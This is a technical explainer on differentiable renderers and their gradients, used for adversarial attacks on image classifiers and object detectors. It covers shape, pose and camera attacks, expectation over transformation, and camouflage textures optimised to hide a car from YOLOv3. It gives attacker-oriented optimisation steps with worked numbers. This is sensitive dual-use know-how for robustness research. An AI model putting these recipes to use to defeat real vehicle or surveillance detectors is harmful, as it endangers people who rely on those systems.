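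The camera's gradient is a further step removed. In NVIDIA's port the lighting comes before the camera, so the camera affects the image only through the projected positions of the vertices. By the chain rule, the gradient for a camera parameter P is

∂L/∂P = Σ ∂L/∂vᵢ · ∂vᵢ/∂P

where vᵢ is the projected position of vertex i. The second factor is exact, but the first is the approximate gradient. In the earlier example with one triangle and one pixel, the triangle's apex received a gradient of −0.075 for each pixel of horizontal movement. Suppose the apex is 10 metres from a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels. Moving the camera 1 metre to the left then shifts the apex 100 pixels to the right, so the apex contributes −0.075 × 100 = −7.5 to the gradient for the camera's position. The multiplication adds no new error, but it passes on every error in the −0.075. In addition, the renderer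 computed that slope with all the other vertices held still, whereas a camera movement shifts them all at once.

| What the attacker changes | How the change reaches a pixel | Gradient in the 2017 renderer |
|---|---|---|
| Texels | Weighted sum of colours, times shading | Exact |
| Lights | Shading | Exact |
| Vertices | Edges of triangles | Approximate |
| | Shading | Exact |
| | Sliding of the pattern | Left out |
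| Camera | Projected positions of the vertices | Approximate |

### Changing the shape or the colours of a mesh

Xiao and colleagues ran otherwise similar experiments in which the attack changed either vertices or colours, using a PyTorch version of the 2017 renderer. They took 3D models of seven classes (aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bottle, chair, dining table and sofa) from the PASCAL3D+ dataset and divided the surfaces into smaller triangles. Each triangle had a single colour, and every object started out uniformly coloured, so a classifier had to recognise it by its shape.

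For each class, they fixed 72 combinations of camera and light. The camera could be at any angle around the object, and anywhere from level with it to directly above it. They kept only combinations in which two classifiers, DenseNet and Inception-v3, both recognised the unaltered object, so each started with 100 percent accuracy. They then tried to make each classifier mistake each image for each of the six other classes, for a total of 3,024 attempts per classifier and type of change.

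The loss had two parts. The first was the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the attacker's target class. (The published formula lacks the minus sign needed for the optimiser to minimise it.) The second kept the change inconspicuous by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels for colours, and differences in the direction or distance that neighbouring vertices moved for shapes. The researchers searched for the best balance between the two parts in five rounds of 1,000 steps each.

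Averaged over all target classes, the shape attack succeeded in 100 percent of cases against DenseNet and 99.8 percent against Inception-v3. The colour attack succeeded in 99.8 percent of cases against DenseNet and 100 percent against Inception-v3. Even for the hardest target classes, every rate was at least 98.6 percent. The colour changes were small, with a root-mean-square size of 0.011 for DenseNet and 0.013 for Inception-v3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3 on a scale from 0 to 255. Xiao and colleagues also showed the altered objects for two seconds each to 49 people, who had to choose between the true class and the attacker's target class. They chose the true class in 99.3 percent of 3,820 answers.

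The colour attack needed only exact gradients, so its success isn't evidence that the approximate gradient works. The shape attack is harder to interpret because moving a vertex also changes the shading. Xiao and colleagues found the largest movements in strongly curved regions close to the camera. They attribute this to shading, since moving a vertex there turns the surface a lot and so changes the pixels drastically. If they are right, the attack may have relied mostly on the exact part of the vertex gradient. Running the attack with the edge gradient switched off would settle this, but they report no such test. We can't tell from the success rates, because both attacks are so close to 100 percent that a better or worse gradient would make little visible difference.

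Two other attacks from the same period suggest that shading is often enough. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2019), Liu, Tao and colleagues built their own differentiable renderer and altered an object's geometry and the scene's lighting to mislead image classifiers. According to Alcorn and colleagues, Liu's group kept the changes in geometry so small that no vertex became visible or hidden, so the attack was much like a change of texture. Xiao and colleagues object that the changes in lighting were visible and harder to carry out outdoors, where an attacker does not control the light.

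In *Adversarial attacks beyond the image space*, a 2017 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2019, Zeng, Liu and colleagues altered surface normals, lighting and material without moving any triangles. They attacked a classifier of 3D shapes and a system that answers questions about pictures. According to Xiao and colleagues, Zeng and Liu's group assumed a known camera and changed the normals pixel by pixel in the flat image, so no edge could cross a pixel. But the altered normals might not belong to any plausible solid shape. When the renderer wasn't differentiable, they had to search without derivatives.

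### More viewpoints, and a detector

The near-perfect success rates apply to a single known camera position for each altered object. Xiao and colleagues also optimised shapes over 5, 10 or 15 views at once and tested them on 20 new views from the same range of compass angles. The attack still had to make the classifier predict one particular wrong class.

| Views used in the optimisation | Success, 45° to 60° | Success, 35° to 70° | Success, 15° to 75° |
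|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

More views raised the rate in every range, but even with 15 views it fell from 79 to 48 percent as the range widened from 15 to 60 degrees. An attack on a parked car would have to work over a much wider range. The experiment covered only shapes, so the rates for colours are unknown.

To attack the detector YOLOv3, Xiao and colleagues placed an altered object near the things they wanted to hide. In a synthetic room with a desk and a chair, they put a 3D model of a rabbit on the desk and changed either its shape or its colours, which made the detector miss the desk or everything in the room. For an outdoor test, they took a real photograph containing a dog and a bicycle, estimated the light of the sky with another group's software, and rendered an object into the picture. Altering the object's shape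 made the detector miss the dog in one version and the bicycle in another. These are individual demonstrations without success rates. They also differ from the usual attack on cars, which aims to hide the painted object itself.

### Recovering a camera from an outline

A differentiable renderer simplifies how light behaves, and an adversarial pattern or shape may depend on that simplification to fool a classifier. Xiao and colleagues tested this by rendering their altered shapes in Mitsuba, a renderer that also models shadows and light bouncing between surfaces. They used the same camera and light settings and gave the images to the same classifiers. They treated Mitsuba as non-differentiable, although later versions return gradients.

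On average, DenseNet mislabelled 59.8 percent of these images and Inception-v3 60.9 percent. The rate varied with the original attack's target class, from 32.1 percent for chairs to 83.3 percent for bicycles, both with Inception-v3. The classifiers rarely gave the label the attacker wanted. Xiao and colleagues had made sure that the classifiers recognised the unaltered objects in the 2017 renderer's images, but the rates lack a baseline for Mitsuba, so some of the errors there may come from the change of renderer and not from the altered shape.

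They then made the task harder by assuming that the attacker doesn't know the camera and light settings. The attacker has the original mesh, the classifier or detector, and one Mitsuba image with a mask M that marks the object's pixels. The attack has four steps:

1. Find the camera by adjusting its distance, compass angle, elevation and tilt until the object's rendered outline matches the mask. The loss is ‖R_mask(S; P) − M‖², where R_mask draws the object S as a plain silhouette from camera P.
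2. Find the light by adjusting five directional lights and one ambient light until the rendered object resembles the object in the Mitsuba image.
3. Optimise the shape under the estimated camera and light, with small random changes to both so that errors in the estimates matter less.
4. Render the altered shape in Mitsuba with the original settings and run the classifier or detector on the result.

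The camera search in step 1 relies entirely on the approximate gradient. A silhouette has no shading or pattern, so every pixel is either on the object or off it, and the true derivative with respect to the camera is zero almost everywhere. Step 2 uses the exact gradient with respect to the lights.

Xiao and colleagues show one successful scene for a classifier and one for a detector. The classifier labelled an aeroplane as a hammerhead shark, as intended, and an altered rabbit made the detector miss the leftmost chair in a room. The approximate gradient must have brought the camera close enough for the attack to work in both scenes, but two successes are too few to show how often the search fails. In CARLA an attacker would not need the approximate gradient, because the simulation program places the camera itself.

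### Searching for a bad pose

Matching an outline is an easy task for the approximate gradient because each wrong pixel along the outline indicates which way to move. Alcorn and colleagues used it for a harder task. They looked for positions and angles at which a classifier would mislabel an object, without changing the object's shape or colours. A pose has only six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. They collected 30 detailed 3D models of things found in or near traffic, including a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light, and rendered them against a plain background.

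Making Inception-v3 give some wrong label required no gradient, because its median accuracy across 30 objects in random poses was only 3.09 percent. Tilting an object about 8 degrees from a correctly labelled pose could cause an error. The classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50 also failed on more than 99 percent of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled. YOLOv3 recognised the object in 24.5 percent of such poses, compared with 81.0 percent of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. Retraining AlexNet on bad poses cut its error rate on the same 30 objects from 99.67 to 6.7 percent, but it still failed on 89.2 percent of poses of seven new objects from the same classes.

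Alcorn and colleagues needed an optimiser to target a particular wrong label. For each object, they chose the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often and compared three methods, with 50 runs per label. Each run started from the most promising of 300 random poses and lasted 100 steps.

One method kept drawing random poses. Another used ModernGL, an ordinary renderer without gradients, and estimated the gradient by finite differences. It changed each pose parameter slightly in both directions, rendered the object each time and divided the difference in loss by the size of the change. The third method followed the approximate gradient of the 2017 renderer. The median share of runs that reached the target label was 78 percent for random search, 92 percent for finite differences and 32 percent for the approximate gradient.

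Alcorn and colleagues warn that the 32 percent is not directly comparable with the other two rates, because they had to match the lighting of the two renderers by eye and subdivide the meshes for the 2017 renderer, from about 10,000 triangles per object to about 148,000. But in unpublished preliminary tests that used only the 2017 renderer, they also found finite differences more stable and more effective. Differences between renderers can't explain that result, so the approximate gradient itself probably caused the worse results.

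They call the gradient "surprisingly noisy" and tried two remedies. Replacing the single rotation of the object with a chain of 50 rotations helped, and the 32 percent already includes this improvement. Rendering from six cameras and following the gradient of the most successful view lowered the success rate from 44 to 23 percent for a bald eagle and from 15 to 4 percent for a cat.

The noise may come partly from how the gradient works. Subdividing the meshes probably left many triangles smaller than a pixel, with edges very close to the pixels' centres, and Kato found the method unstable at such short distances. The 2017 derivation also leaves out the sliding of the pattern, which matters for objects with detailed textures. Finite differences include edges, shading and sliding patterns because they compare complete images. However, nobody has tested these explanations separately, and the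 loss itself was hard to optimise because it had many local minima.

The result is relevant to camera position because turning an object in front of a camera produces almost the same image as moving the camera around the object. Only the shading differs, because the lamp stays still. An attacker who used the approximate gradient to find the camera position where a detector performs worst should therefore expect similar problems. The result does not apply to texture attacks, where the gradient is exact.

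Finite differences are practical for a pose because it has only a few numbers to change, unlike a car texture. Alcorn and colleagues described each angle by its sine and cosine, which gave nine parameters and 18 renderings per step. This was feasible because ModernGL was several orders of magnitude faster than the 2017 renderer. Random search used only one rendering per step, so the gap between 92 and 78 percent overstates the value of the gradient.

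All the results on shapes and poses date from 2018 and concern convolutional networks of that time: the classifiers DenseNet, Inception-v3, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and the detector YOLOv3. The success rates do not predict how a current vision model would respond to the same objects. The renderer determines which gradients are exact and which are approximate, whichever model is attacked.

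## How do other differentiable renderers solve the same problem, and when does the choice matter?

Kato et al.'s renderer draws an ordinary image and substitutes a designed gradient in the backward pass. Loper and Black's OpenDR does the same with a different rule. Most later renderers instead change the image so that a pixel's colour varies gradually as an edge passes over it, which gives the colour a useful derivative.

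### Estimating the gradient from the finished image

OpenDR treats a small movement of a surface as a shift of the image patch that shows it. If the patch shifts one pixel to the right, each pixel takes on the colour of its left neighbour. OpenDR therefore estimates the effect of a shift from the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, usually as half the difference between the left and right neighbours. Next to an object's outline, it uses the difference on one side only, so that the estimate doesn't mix two surfaces. On the outline itself, it uses both neighbours again, which assumes that the surface hidden just behind the edge looks like the visible pixel beside it.

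If a triangle with a brightness of 0.8 sits on a background of 0.2, a pixel on its right-hand edge has a left neighbour of 0.8 and a right neighbour of 0.2. OpenDR therefore estimates that the pixel brightens by 0.3 for each pixel the triangle moves to the right. Unlike Kato et al.'s gradient, this estimate doesn't depend on the loss. It also has a much shorter reach, because a background pixel a few pixels from the triangle has neighbours of its own colour and contributes nothing. Loper and Black extended the reach by comparing blurred, shrunken copies of the images. In their body-fitting experiment, the simulated body could then start up to a metre from the real one.

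Laine, Hellsten and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* that OpenDR's rule also wrongly moves highlights along with the rest of the patch. If a flat, shiny panel slides sideways, a lamp's reflection in it stays where it is, but OpenDR computes the gradient as if the reflection moved with the panel.

### Blurring the triangles

In Soft Rasterizer, Liu and colleagues let every triangle cover every pixel to some degree. The coverage of a pixel by triangle j is

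Dⱼ = sigmoid(± d² / σ), with sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where d is the distance from the pixel's centre to the triangle's nearest edge and σ sets the width of the blur. The sign is plus inside the triangle and minus outside, so the coverage is 0.5 on the edge, close to 1 deep inside and close to 0 far away.

Suppose the pixel's centre lies 1 pixel outside the edge and σ is 1, measured in square pixels. The coverage is sigmoid(−1) = 0.27, where an ordinary rasteriser would give 0. If the edge moves towards the pixel, the coverage rises at a rate of D(1 − D) · 2d / σ, which is 0.39 per pixel of movement. Other blur widths give these values:

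| σ | Coverage 1 pixel inside | Coverage 1 pixel outside | Slope 1 pixel outside | Slope 5 pixels outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

With σ at 0.1 the edge is sharp, but even the pixel next to it has almost no gradient. With σ at 10 a pixel 5 units away has a usable gradient, but the pixels on either side of the edge are almost the same grey.

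The pixel's colour is a weighted average of the triangles' colours Cⱼ and the background colour C_b:

I = Σ wⱼ Cⱼ + w_b C_b

wⱼ = Dⱼ e^(zⱼ/γ) / (Σₖ Dₖ e^(zₖ/γ) + e^(ε/γ))

Here z runs from 0 for the farthest visible distance to 1 for the nearest, γ sets how strongly near triangles outweigh far ones, and ε is a small constant that gives the background some weight. If z and γ are both 0.5 in the example, and ε is treated as zero, the triangle's term is 0.27 × e = 0.73 and the background's is 1, so the triangle's weight is 0.73 / 1.73 = 0.42. With the same colours as before, the pixel has a brightness of 0.45, compared with 0.2 in an ordinary rasteriser.

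The depth term can outweigh the coverage. Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.0001 by default, which makes the depth term in the example e⁵⁰⁰⁰, and the formula gives almost all of the pixel to a triangle that doesn't cover it. For silhouettes, they leave depth out and use 1 − Π(1 − Dⱼ), the probability that at least one triangle covers the pixel. In the example, this probability is 0.27.

Every triangle has some weight, so hidden triangles and depth also receive gradients. The derivative of the pixel with respect to z is (w / γ)(C − I), or about 0.29 in the example, so the optimiser can bring a triangle forward if its colour would lower the loss. Kato et al.'s renderer can't do this. The drawback is that solid surfaces become transparent near their edges, and Laine and colleagues object that the user has to tune the blur to balance a correct image against a useful gradient.

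Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D*, kept the blur but split the renderer into a rasteriser and a shader. The rasteriser finds the K nearest triangles for each pixel and returns their identities, the pixel's position within each, and its distance from their edges. The shader, a short Python program, turns this list into a colour. The silhouette formula takes two lines of code, and PyTorch computes the gradient. A user can therefore replace the soft blending with a hard choice of the nearest triangle without changing the rasteriser.

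PyTorch3D limits each pixel to K triangles, which did no harm in a test that reconstructed shapes from single images. The error was the Chamfer distance, an average squared distance between points on the reconstructed and true surfaces. With the original simple network and images of 64 × 64 pixels, PyTorch3D's error was 0.989 and Soft Rasterizer's was 1.475. A better network reduced the errors to 0.296 and 0.316, and with that network at 128 × 128 pixels they were 0.293 and 0.301. Changing the network affected the error more than the choice between these two renderers.

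### Why a renderer has to be continuous

Petersen, Goldluecke and colleagues (2022) observe in *GenDR* that an ordinary renderer is already differentiable almost everywhere, although people often say that rasterisation isn't differentiable. But it is not continuous. In the earlier example with one triangle and one pixel, the colour changes only in two jumps, so the derivative is zero everywhere else. If the colour changed along a ramp instead, the derivative would be non-zero on the ramp, even if it didn't exist at the kink at each end. Petersen and colleagues therefore require a differentiable renderer to be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere.

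They write coverage as F(d / τ), where d is now positive inside the triangle and negative outside, τ is the blur width, and F is the cumulative function of a probability distribution. A step function gives the ordinary rasteriser. A uniform distribution gives a straight ramp, which they identify with Kato et al.'s approximate gradient. Soft Rasterizer applies the logistic function to the squared distance, which has the odd side effect of making the slope zero when the edge passes exactly through the pixel's centre.

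Petersen and colleagues combined many distributions with many ways of merging overlapping triangles, which gave 1,242 renderers. They tested all of them on deforming a sphere into an aeroplane within 100 steps and on recovering the camera position for a picture of a teapot. On the aeroplane task, distributions whose tails fall off exponentially did well, the uniform distribution did poorly, and squaring the distance usually made results worse.

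In Kato et al.'s single-image reconstruction test, however, the uniform distribution, which gives a straight ramp, had the best average of 30 selected renderers, with an intersection over union of 0.623. Soft Rasterizer's formula scored 0.622 in the same experiment, and a Gaussian blur 0.613. The published score for Kato et al.'s renderer is 0.602. A straight ramp therefore works about as well as Soft Rasterizer's curve when the renderer also uses it to draw the image, which suggests that the shape of Kato et al.'s ramp wasn't the reason for their renderer's lower score. The training settings also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

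### Gradients from antialiasing

Nvdiffrast, the renderer that Laine and colleagues built at NVIDIA, softens only the pixels that touch an outline. It starts with an ordinary, hard rasterisation on the graphics card. It then looks for neighbouring pixels that show different triangles, finds where the outline crosses the line between their centres, and mixes the two colours according to that position. Games use similar methods to smooth jagged edges.

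Pixel A is centred at x = 0 and shows the triangle, which has a brightness of 0.8. Pixel B is centred at x = 1 and shows the background, which has a brightness of 0.2. The border between the pixels is at x = 0.5, so if the triangle's outline crosses at x = 0.7, the triangle reaches 0.2 of the way into B, and B gets a brightness of 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.32. Moving the outline to the right brightens B at a rate of 0.6 per pixel. This rate is the true derivative of the image that nvdiffrast draws, and it doesn't depend on the loss.

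The mixing is exact only for long vertical and horizontal edges. For a long diagonal edge halfway between the two centres, the coverage is off by an eighth of a pixel. Nvdiffrast also ignores any triangle so small that it contains no pixel centre, so it can miss an outline on a very fine mesh. Laine and colleagues tested how much this matters by recovering the corners and colours of a cube from tiny images. The method succeeded at 4 × 4 pixels, where the average triangle covered about half a pixel, and failed at 2 × 2. They excluded runs in which the cube folded into itself irreversibly, about a quarter of those at 4 × 4.

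Laine and colleagues deliberately give hidden triangles no gradient, because in their view an object that doesn't affect the image should have a gradient of zero. In their renderer, pixels far from an outline also don't contribute to its gradient, whereas in Soft Rasterizer they can.

### Light transport and soft blobs

Mitsuba 3 and similar renderers capture shadows and light bounced off other surfaces by averaging over random light paths through the scene. Edges still cause trouble, because a path either hits an object or misses it. Petersen and colleagues mention two remedies. Li and colleagues (2018) placed extra samples on the edges, and Loubet and colleagues (2019) rewrote the integral over light paths to handle the jumps at edges.

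Mitsuba 2 used Loubet's method. According to Laine and colleagues, its edge gradients were correct only where four samples were enough to tell which surface hid which, and rendering with full light transport took seconds or minutes. Li's renderer needed about 100 milliseconds for a simple scene at 640 × 480 pixels even with indirect light switched off. These assessments date from 2020 and don't cover the speed or accuracy of Mitsuba 3.

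Gaussian splatting does away with triangles altogether. As Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *R-PGA*, it represents a scene as a large set of soft blobs, each with the density

g(x) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the blob's centre and the matrix Σ its size, stretch and orientation. Each blob also has an opacity α and a colour that can change with the viewing direction. An optimiser adjusts all these numbers until the rendered blobs match a set of photographs. To draw a pixel, the renderer sorts the blobs from near to far and blends them:

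I = Σ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁) Cᵢ

If the front blob has opacity 0.6 and brightness 0.8, and the one behind it has opacity 0.5 and brightness 0.2, the pixel's brightness is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.52, plus a fifth of the brightness of whatever lies behind both. A blob fades out gradually, so moving it changes the pixel smoothly, and the renderer doesn't need a substitute gradient for sharp edges. But the blobs' colours include the lighting in the photographs. A blob on a car door may be bright from one side because the sun was shining on it, and the model doesn't separate the sunlight from the paint.

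### Speed

Laine and colleagues timed three renderers on the same graphics card, an NVIDIA TITAN V, in 2020. These are the times in milliseconds for drawing one image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and computing its gradients:

| Triangles in the mesh | Nvdiffrast | PyTorch3D | Soft Rasterizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 284 | 2.7 | 54 | 21 |
| 43,448 | 2.7 | 83 | 557 |
| 308,170 | 4.1 | 439 | 4,857 |

For the middle mesh, 100,000 renderings would take about 4 minutes with nvdiffrast, 2.3 hours with PyTorch3D and 15 hours with Soft Rasterizer. The test slightly favours nvdiffrast, because it did no lighting and Soft Rasterizer did, but lighting can't account for a factor of 200. Soft Rasterizer is slow because it compares every triangle with every pixel. Each attack step also includes a pass through the detector, so the relative differences in total time would be smaller.

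### Choosing a renderer for a texture

A texture attack doesn't use edge gradients, so how a renderer computes them doesn't matter. OpenDR is unsuitable because it doesn't compute derivatives with respect to texture values. For this purpose, the other mesh renderers differ in the images they draw.

Blurring is a disadvantage when training adversarial textures. Soft Rasterizer gives some weight to triangles on the far side of the car, so the optimiser may change texels hidden from the camera. It also smears the car's outlines in the image given to the detector. PyTorch3D avoids both problems if the user chooses one triangle per pixel and hard blending.

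Texture filtering matters more. If the car is so far away that one pixel covers 20 × 20 texels, a real camera records roughly the average of all 400. A renderer with plain bilinear lookup blends only the four nearest to the pixel's centre, so its gradient, though exact, is the derivative of a badly sampled image. Nvdiffrast uses mipmaps, which are progressively smaller averaged copies of the texture, and reads each pixel from the copies whose texels are about the size of the pixel. In the backward pass, it spreads the gradient over all the texels that went into the average.

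Laine and colleagues measured the effect of mipmaps by learning the texture of a sphere from 20,000 random views at distances between 1.5 and 50 units. The learned texture matched the original to 32.9 decibels with mipmaps and 25.6 without, even though they tuned the step sizes for the version without. If the decibels are the usual peak signal-to-noise ratio, the squared error was about five times as large without mipmaps. The experiment didn't involve a detector, but an attacker who trains on distant views faces the same sampling problem. A pattern that relies on a few texels would average out in a real photograph.

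According to NVIDIA's documentation, nvdiffrast has no built-in cameras, lights or materials, so shading is largely up to the user. Laine and colleagues wrote a shader with mirror-like reflections and a highlight in 18 lines of Python. An attacker who wants glossy car paint has to write something similar or use a renderer such as Mitsuba.

### Choosing a renderer for shape, pose or light

An attacker who changes the car's shape does depend on edge gradients. Nvdiffrast is fast and its gradients agree with its image, but they can't bring a hidden part into view. Soft Rasterizer's gradients can, if the blur is wide enough. The best width depends on the task. Petersen and colleagues began their camera search with a wide blur and narrowed it step by step, because a smoother image makes the right orientation easier to find. They warn that in shape optimisation the same wide blur would make the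 vertices collapse towards the centre.

When estimating pose, the search method can matter more than the renderer. In the earlier cube test, Soft Rasterizer had an average error of 64 degrees with a gradually narrowing blur, compared with 81 for Kato et al.'s renderer. Laine and colleagues got 49 degrees with nvdiffrast, without any blur, by adding random noise to the pose during optimisation. A random search for a good starting pose cut the error to 22 degrees, and including the cube's symmetric positions in the noise cut it to 2.6.

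For a rigid object, an ordinary renderer and finite differences may be enough, as Alcorn and colleagues found with their traffic objects. Finite differences become impractical when there are many parameters. In Loper and Black's 2014 timings, they were 1.75 times faster than OpenDR's derivatives for the six parameters of a pose, but about 80 times slower for the positions of all 514 vertices of the same mesh.

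An attacker who optimises lights needs a renderer that models the lighting effects they want to exploit. A simple shading formula is enough to compute the brightness of a door facing a lamp, but a shadow across the door, or light reflected onto it from a wet road, requires a renderer that simulates light transport.

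## How is one texture optimised to work from many viewpoints?

The attacker minimises the average loss over many randomly chosen views of the object. The gradient from a single image improves the texture only for the camera that took that image, and the same change may do nothing, or do harm, from another side. The quantity to minimise is

J(T) = E[ L(f(R(T, P))) ]

where R renders the object with texture T from camera P, f is the detector, L is the loss, and E is the average over a distribution of cameras that the attacker chooses.

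### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this method as expectation over transformation (EOT). A transformation t is anything that alters the pattern on its way to the classifier, such as rotation, a change of distance, brighter light or camera noise. They wanted the classifier to output one particular wrong label y, so they maximised

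E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖ ]

where x is the original texture and x′ the altered one. LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive, and λ sets how heavily visible changes count.

For a fixed pose, they wrote the rendered image as Mx + b, the same linear relation as I = A T + B above. They modified an ordinary renderer to output the texture position behind each pixel, and built M and b from these positions. They then differentiated this expression, so they needed no approximate gradient.

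The simulated test used ten 3D models with 20 adversarial textures each, and the attacker's target label for each texture was chosen at random. Each of the 200 textures was tested in 100 random poses. The classifier, Inception-v3, gave the target label in 83.4 percent of the images on average, though the rate was much lower for some textures. It gave the correct label in 1.1 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for the original textures.

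They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball in colour and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle, as intended, in 82 percent of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 percent, and recognised a turtle in 2 percent. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 percent and recognised it in 10 percent. It had recognised the unaltered prints every time. The photographers chose the viewpoints by walking around the objects, so the percentages don't estimate the success rate for random views, but the choice of viewpoints can't explain a fall in recognition from 100 to 2 percent. The experiment shows little about distance, because the simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3 units from the object.

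### One step of the optimisation

For the parked car, one step looks like this:

1. Draw a batch of cameras at random, each with its own distance, height and compass angle, and often a random light or background as well.
2. Render the car from each camera with the current texture.
3. Run the detector on each image and compute the loss.
4. Backpropagate each loss to the pixels, and from there to the texels that the view shows.
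5. Average the texel gradients over the batch.
6. Subtract a small multiple of the average from the texture, and clip the colours to the valid range.

Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 poses. Computing a new pose was slow, so at each step they reused up to 32 poses from the previous batch and drew at least eight new ones.

Suppose a batch has three views, and a texel on the car's left door appears in the first two, with loss gradients of +0.4 and −0.1. The third camera is on the right of the car, so the texel's gradient in that view is zero. The mean gradient is (0.4 − 0.1 + 0) / 3 = +0.1. With a step size of 0.5, the texel becomes 0.05 darker. The loss falls by about 0.02 in the first view and rises by about 0.005 in the second, so the average over the three views falls by about 0.005.

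### Conflicting views and neglected texels

If the two gradients had been +0.4 and −0.4, they would have cancelled and left the texel unchanged, although either view alone would have changed it a lot. Views can conflict in this way because a texel's effect on the detector depends on the surrounding pixels, which differ from view to view.

Texels that appear in few views change slowly under plain gradient descent. If a texel under the bumper appears in one view out of 20, with a gradient of 0.4 each time, its average gradient is 0.02. A texel that appears in half the views with the same gradient has an average of 0.2, so it moves ten times as far. The Adam optimiser narrows the gap by dividing each texel's step by the size of its recent gradients, but it can't help a texel that appears in no view.

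Distance also leaves some texels without a gradient. Suppose the door takes up 200 × 200 texels but fills only 40 × 40 pixels in a distant view. If each pixel blends four texels, at most 6,400 of the 40,000 texels (16 percent) receive a gradient. The others keep their old colours, even though they lie beside texels that change.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, tried to fix both the gaps and the conflicts. To fill the gaps, they gave each skipped texel the gradient of the nearest sampled texel within a set radius. The rendered image doesn't depend on the skipped texels, so the copied values aren't its derivatives. This texture attack therefore uses an invented gradient, though one unrelated to Kato et al.'s. Mipmaps address the same problem with an exact gradient.

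For the conflicts, they sort the views in a batch by loss, with the highest first. They then remove from each gradient the part that points along, or against, the gradients before it:

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂ · g₁ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁

For example, a texture of only two texels might have the gradient g₁ = (1, 0) in the view with the highest loss and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) in another view. Their plain average is (0.2, 0.4), and descending along it lowers the loss in both views at a rate of 0.2. The formula turns g₂ into (0, 0.8), so the average becomes (0.5, 0.4), and the loss falls at a rate of 0.5 in the hardest view but only 0.02 in the other. The method therefore gives priority to the views where the attack is weakest. It also prevents several cameras at nearly the same spot from being counted several times.

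Liang and colleagues optimised textures against YOLOv3 on 20,000 CARLA images. YOLOv3's average precision for cars, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, was 90.17 percent on the unpainted car. The rest of this section uses the same measure unless otherwise stated.

| Method | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 11.75 | 40.95 |
| With copied gradients | 3.45 | 18.33 |
| With conflict removal | 8.63 | 31.63 |
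| With both | 2.16 | 14.57 |

Filling the gaps helped more than removing the conflicts on both detectors, but it made each step 18 percent slower, compared with 4.6 percent for removing the conflicts. Mipmaps might have produced some of the same improvement, but the comparison doesn't include them.

### Choosing the cameras

The distribution of cameras is the attacker's assumption about where the real camera will be. For example, a roadside camera 6 metres above the road that photographs cars 10 to 30 metres away along the ground looks down at angles between about 31 and 11 degrees. An attacker who samples only these angles can optimise the whole texture for them, but the texture may then fail against a dashboard camera in the car behind.

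Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required larger changes to the texture, and they warn that EOT guarantees nothing outside the chosen range. *MeshAdv* similarly found that the success rate of altered shapes fell as the range of angles widened. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) focuses on this trade-off between success and the range of transformations for adversarial patches.

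Some attackers optimise a texture over a narrow range of viewpoints and test it over a wider one. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) optimised a car texture with cameras 5 metres away, looking down at 15 degrees, from 12 compass angles. They also shrank the finished images at random, to as little as a quarter of their size, which roughly imitates a car 20 metres away. They then tested the texture at distances of 5 to 15 metres and downward angles of 0 to 45 degrees. The downward angle affected the results more than the distance or compass angle did, possibly because it was the only one of the three that they kept fixed during optimisation.

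Sampling more viewpoints can't solve every problem. With the texture by Liang and colleagues, YOLOv3's average precision was zero at elevations of 15 degrees and above, but 12.53 percent at ground level. They attribute the difference to the tyres, which are visible from ground level and carry no texture. High and distant views can also make an attack look stronger than it is, because detectors can miss the unpainted car too. YOLOv3 scored only 45.30 percent on the unpainted car from 60 degrees. In the 50-metre tests in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024), the detector missed the unpainted car in 15.14 percent of images.

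### The average view and the worst view

A low average can hide a view in which the attack fails. Suppose the detector gives these "car" scores to a car with two different textures:

| Texture | Front | Side | Rear | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the loss is the score itself, minimising the average favours A, and minimising the score from the worst view favours B. Which texture hides the car better depends on the detector's threshold, the score above which it reports an object. At a threshold of 0.5, B hides the car from all three sides, while A fails from the rear. At 0.3, B fails from every side, while A still works from two.

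Minimising the worst view is harder, because at each step only one view supplies the gradient, and progress there may undo progress elsewhere. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, describe a compromise. They give each of K groups of transformations a weight wᵢ and solve

min over x, max over w: Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(x) − (γ/2) Σ (wᵢ − 1/K)²

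where x is the adversarial pattern and Fᵢ its average loss in group i. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. The maximisation moves weight to the groups with the highest loss, and the second term pulls the weights back towards equality. If no weight reaches zero, the solution is

wᵢ = 1/K + (Fᵢ − F̄) / γ

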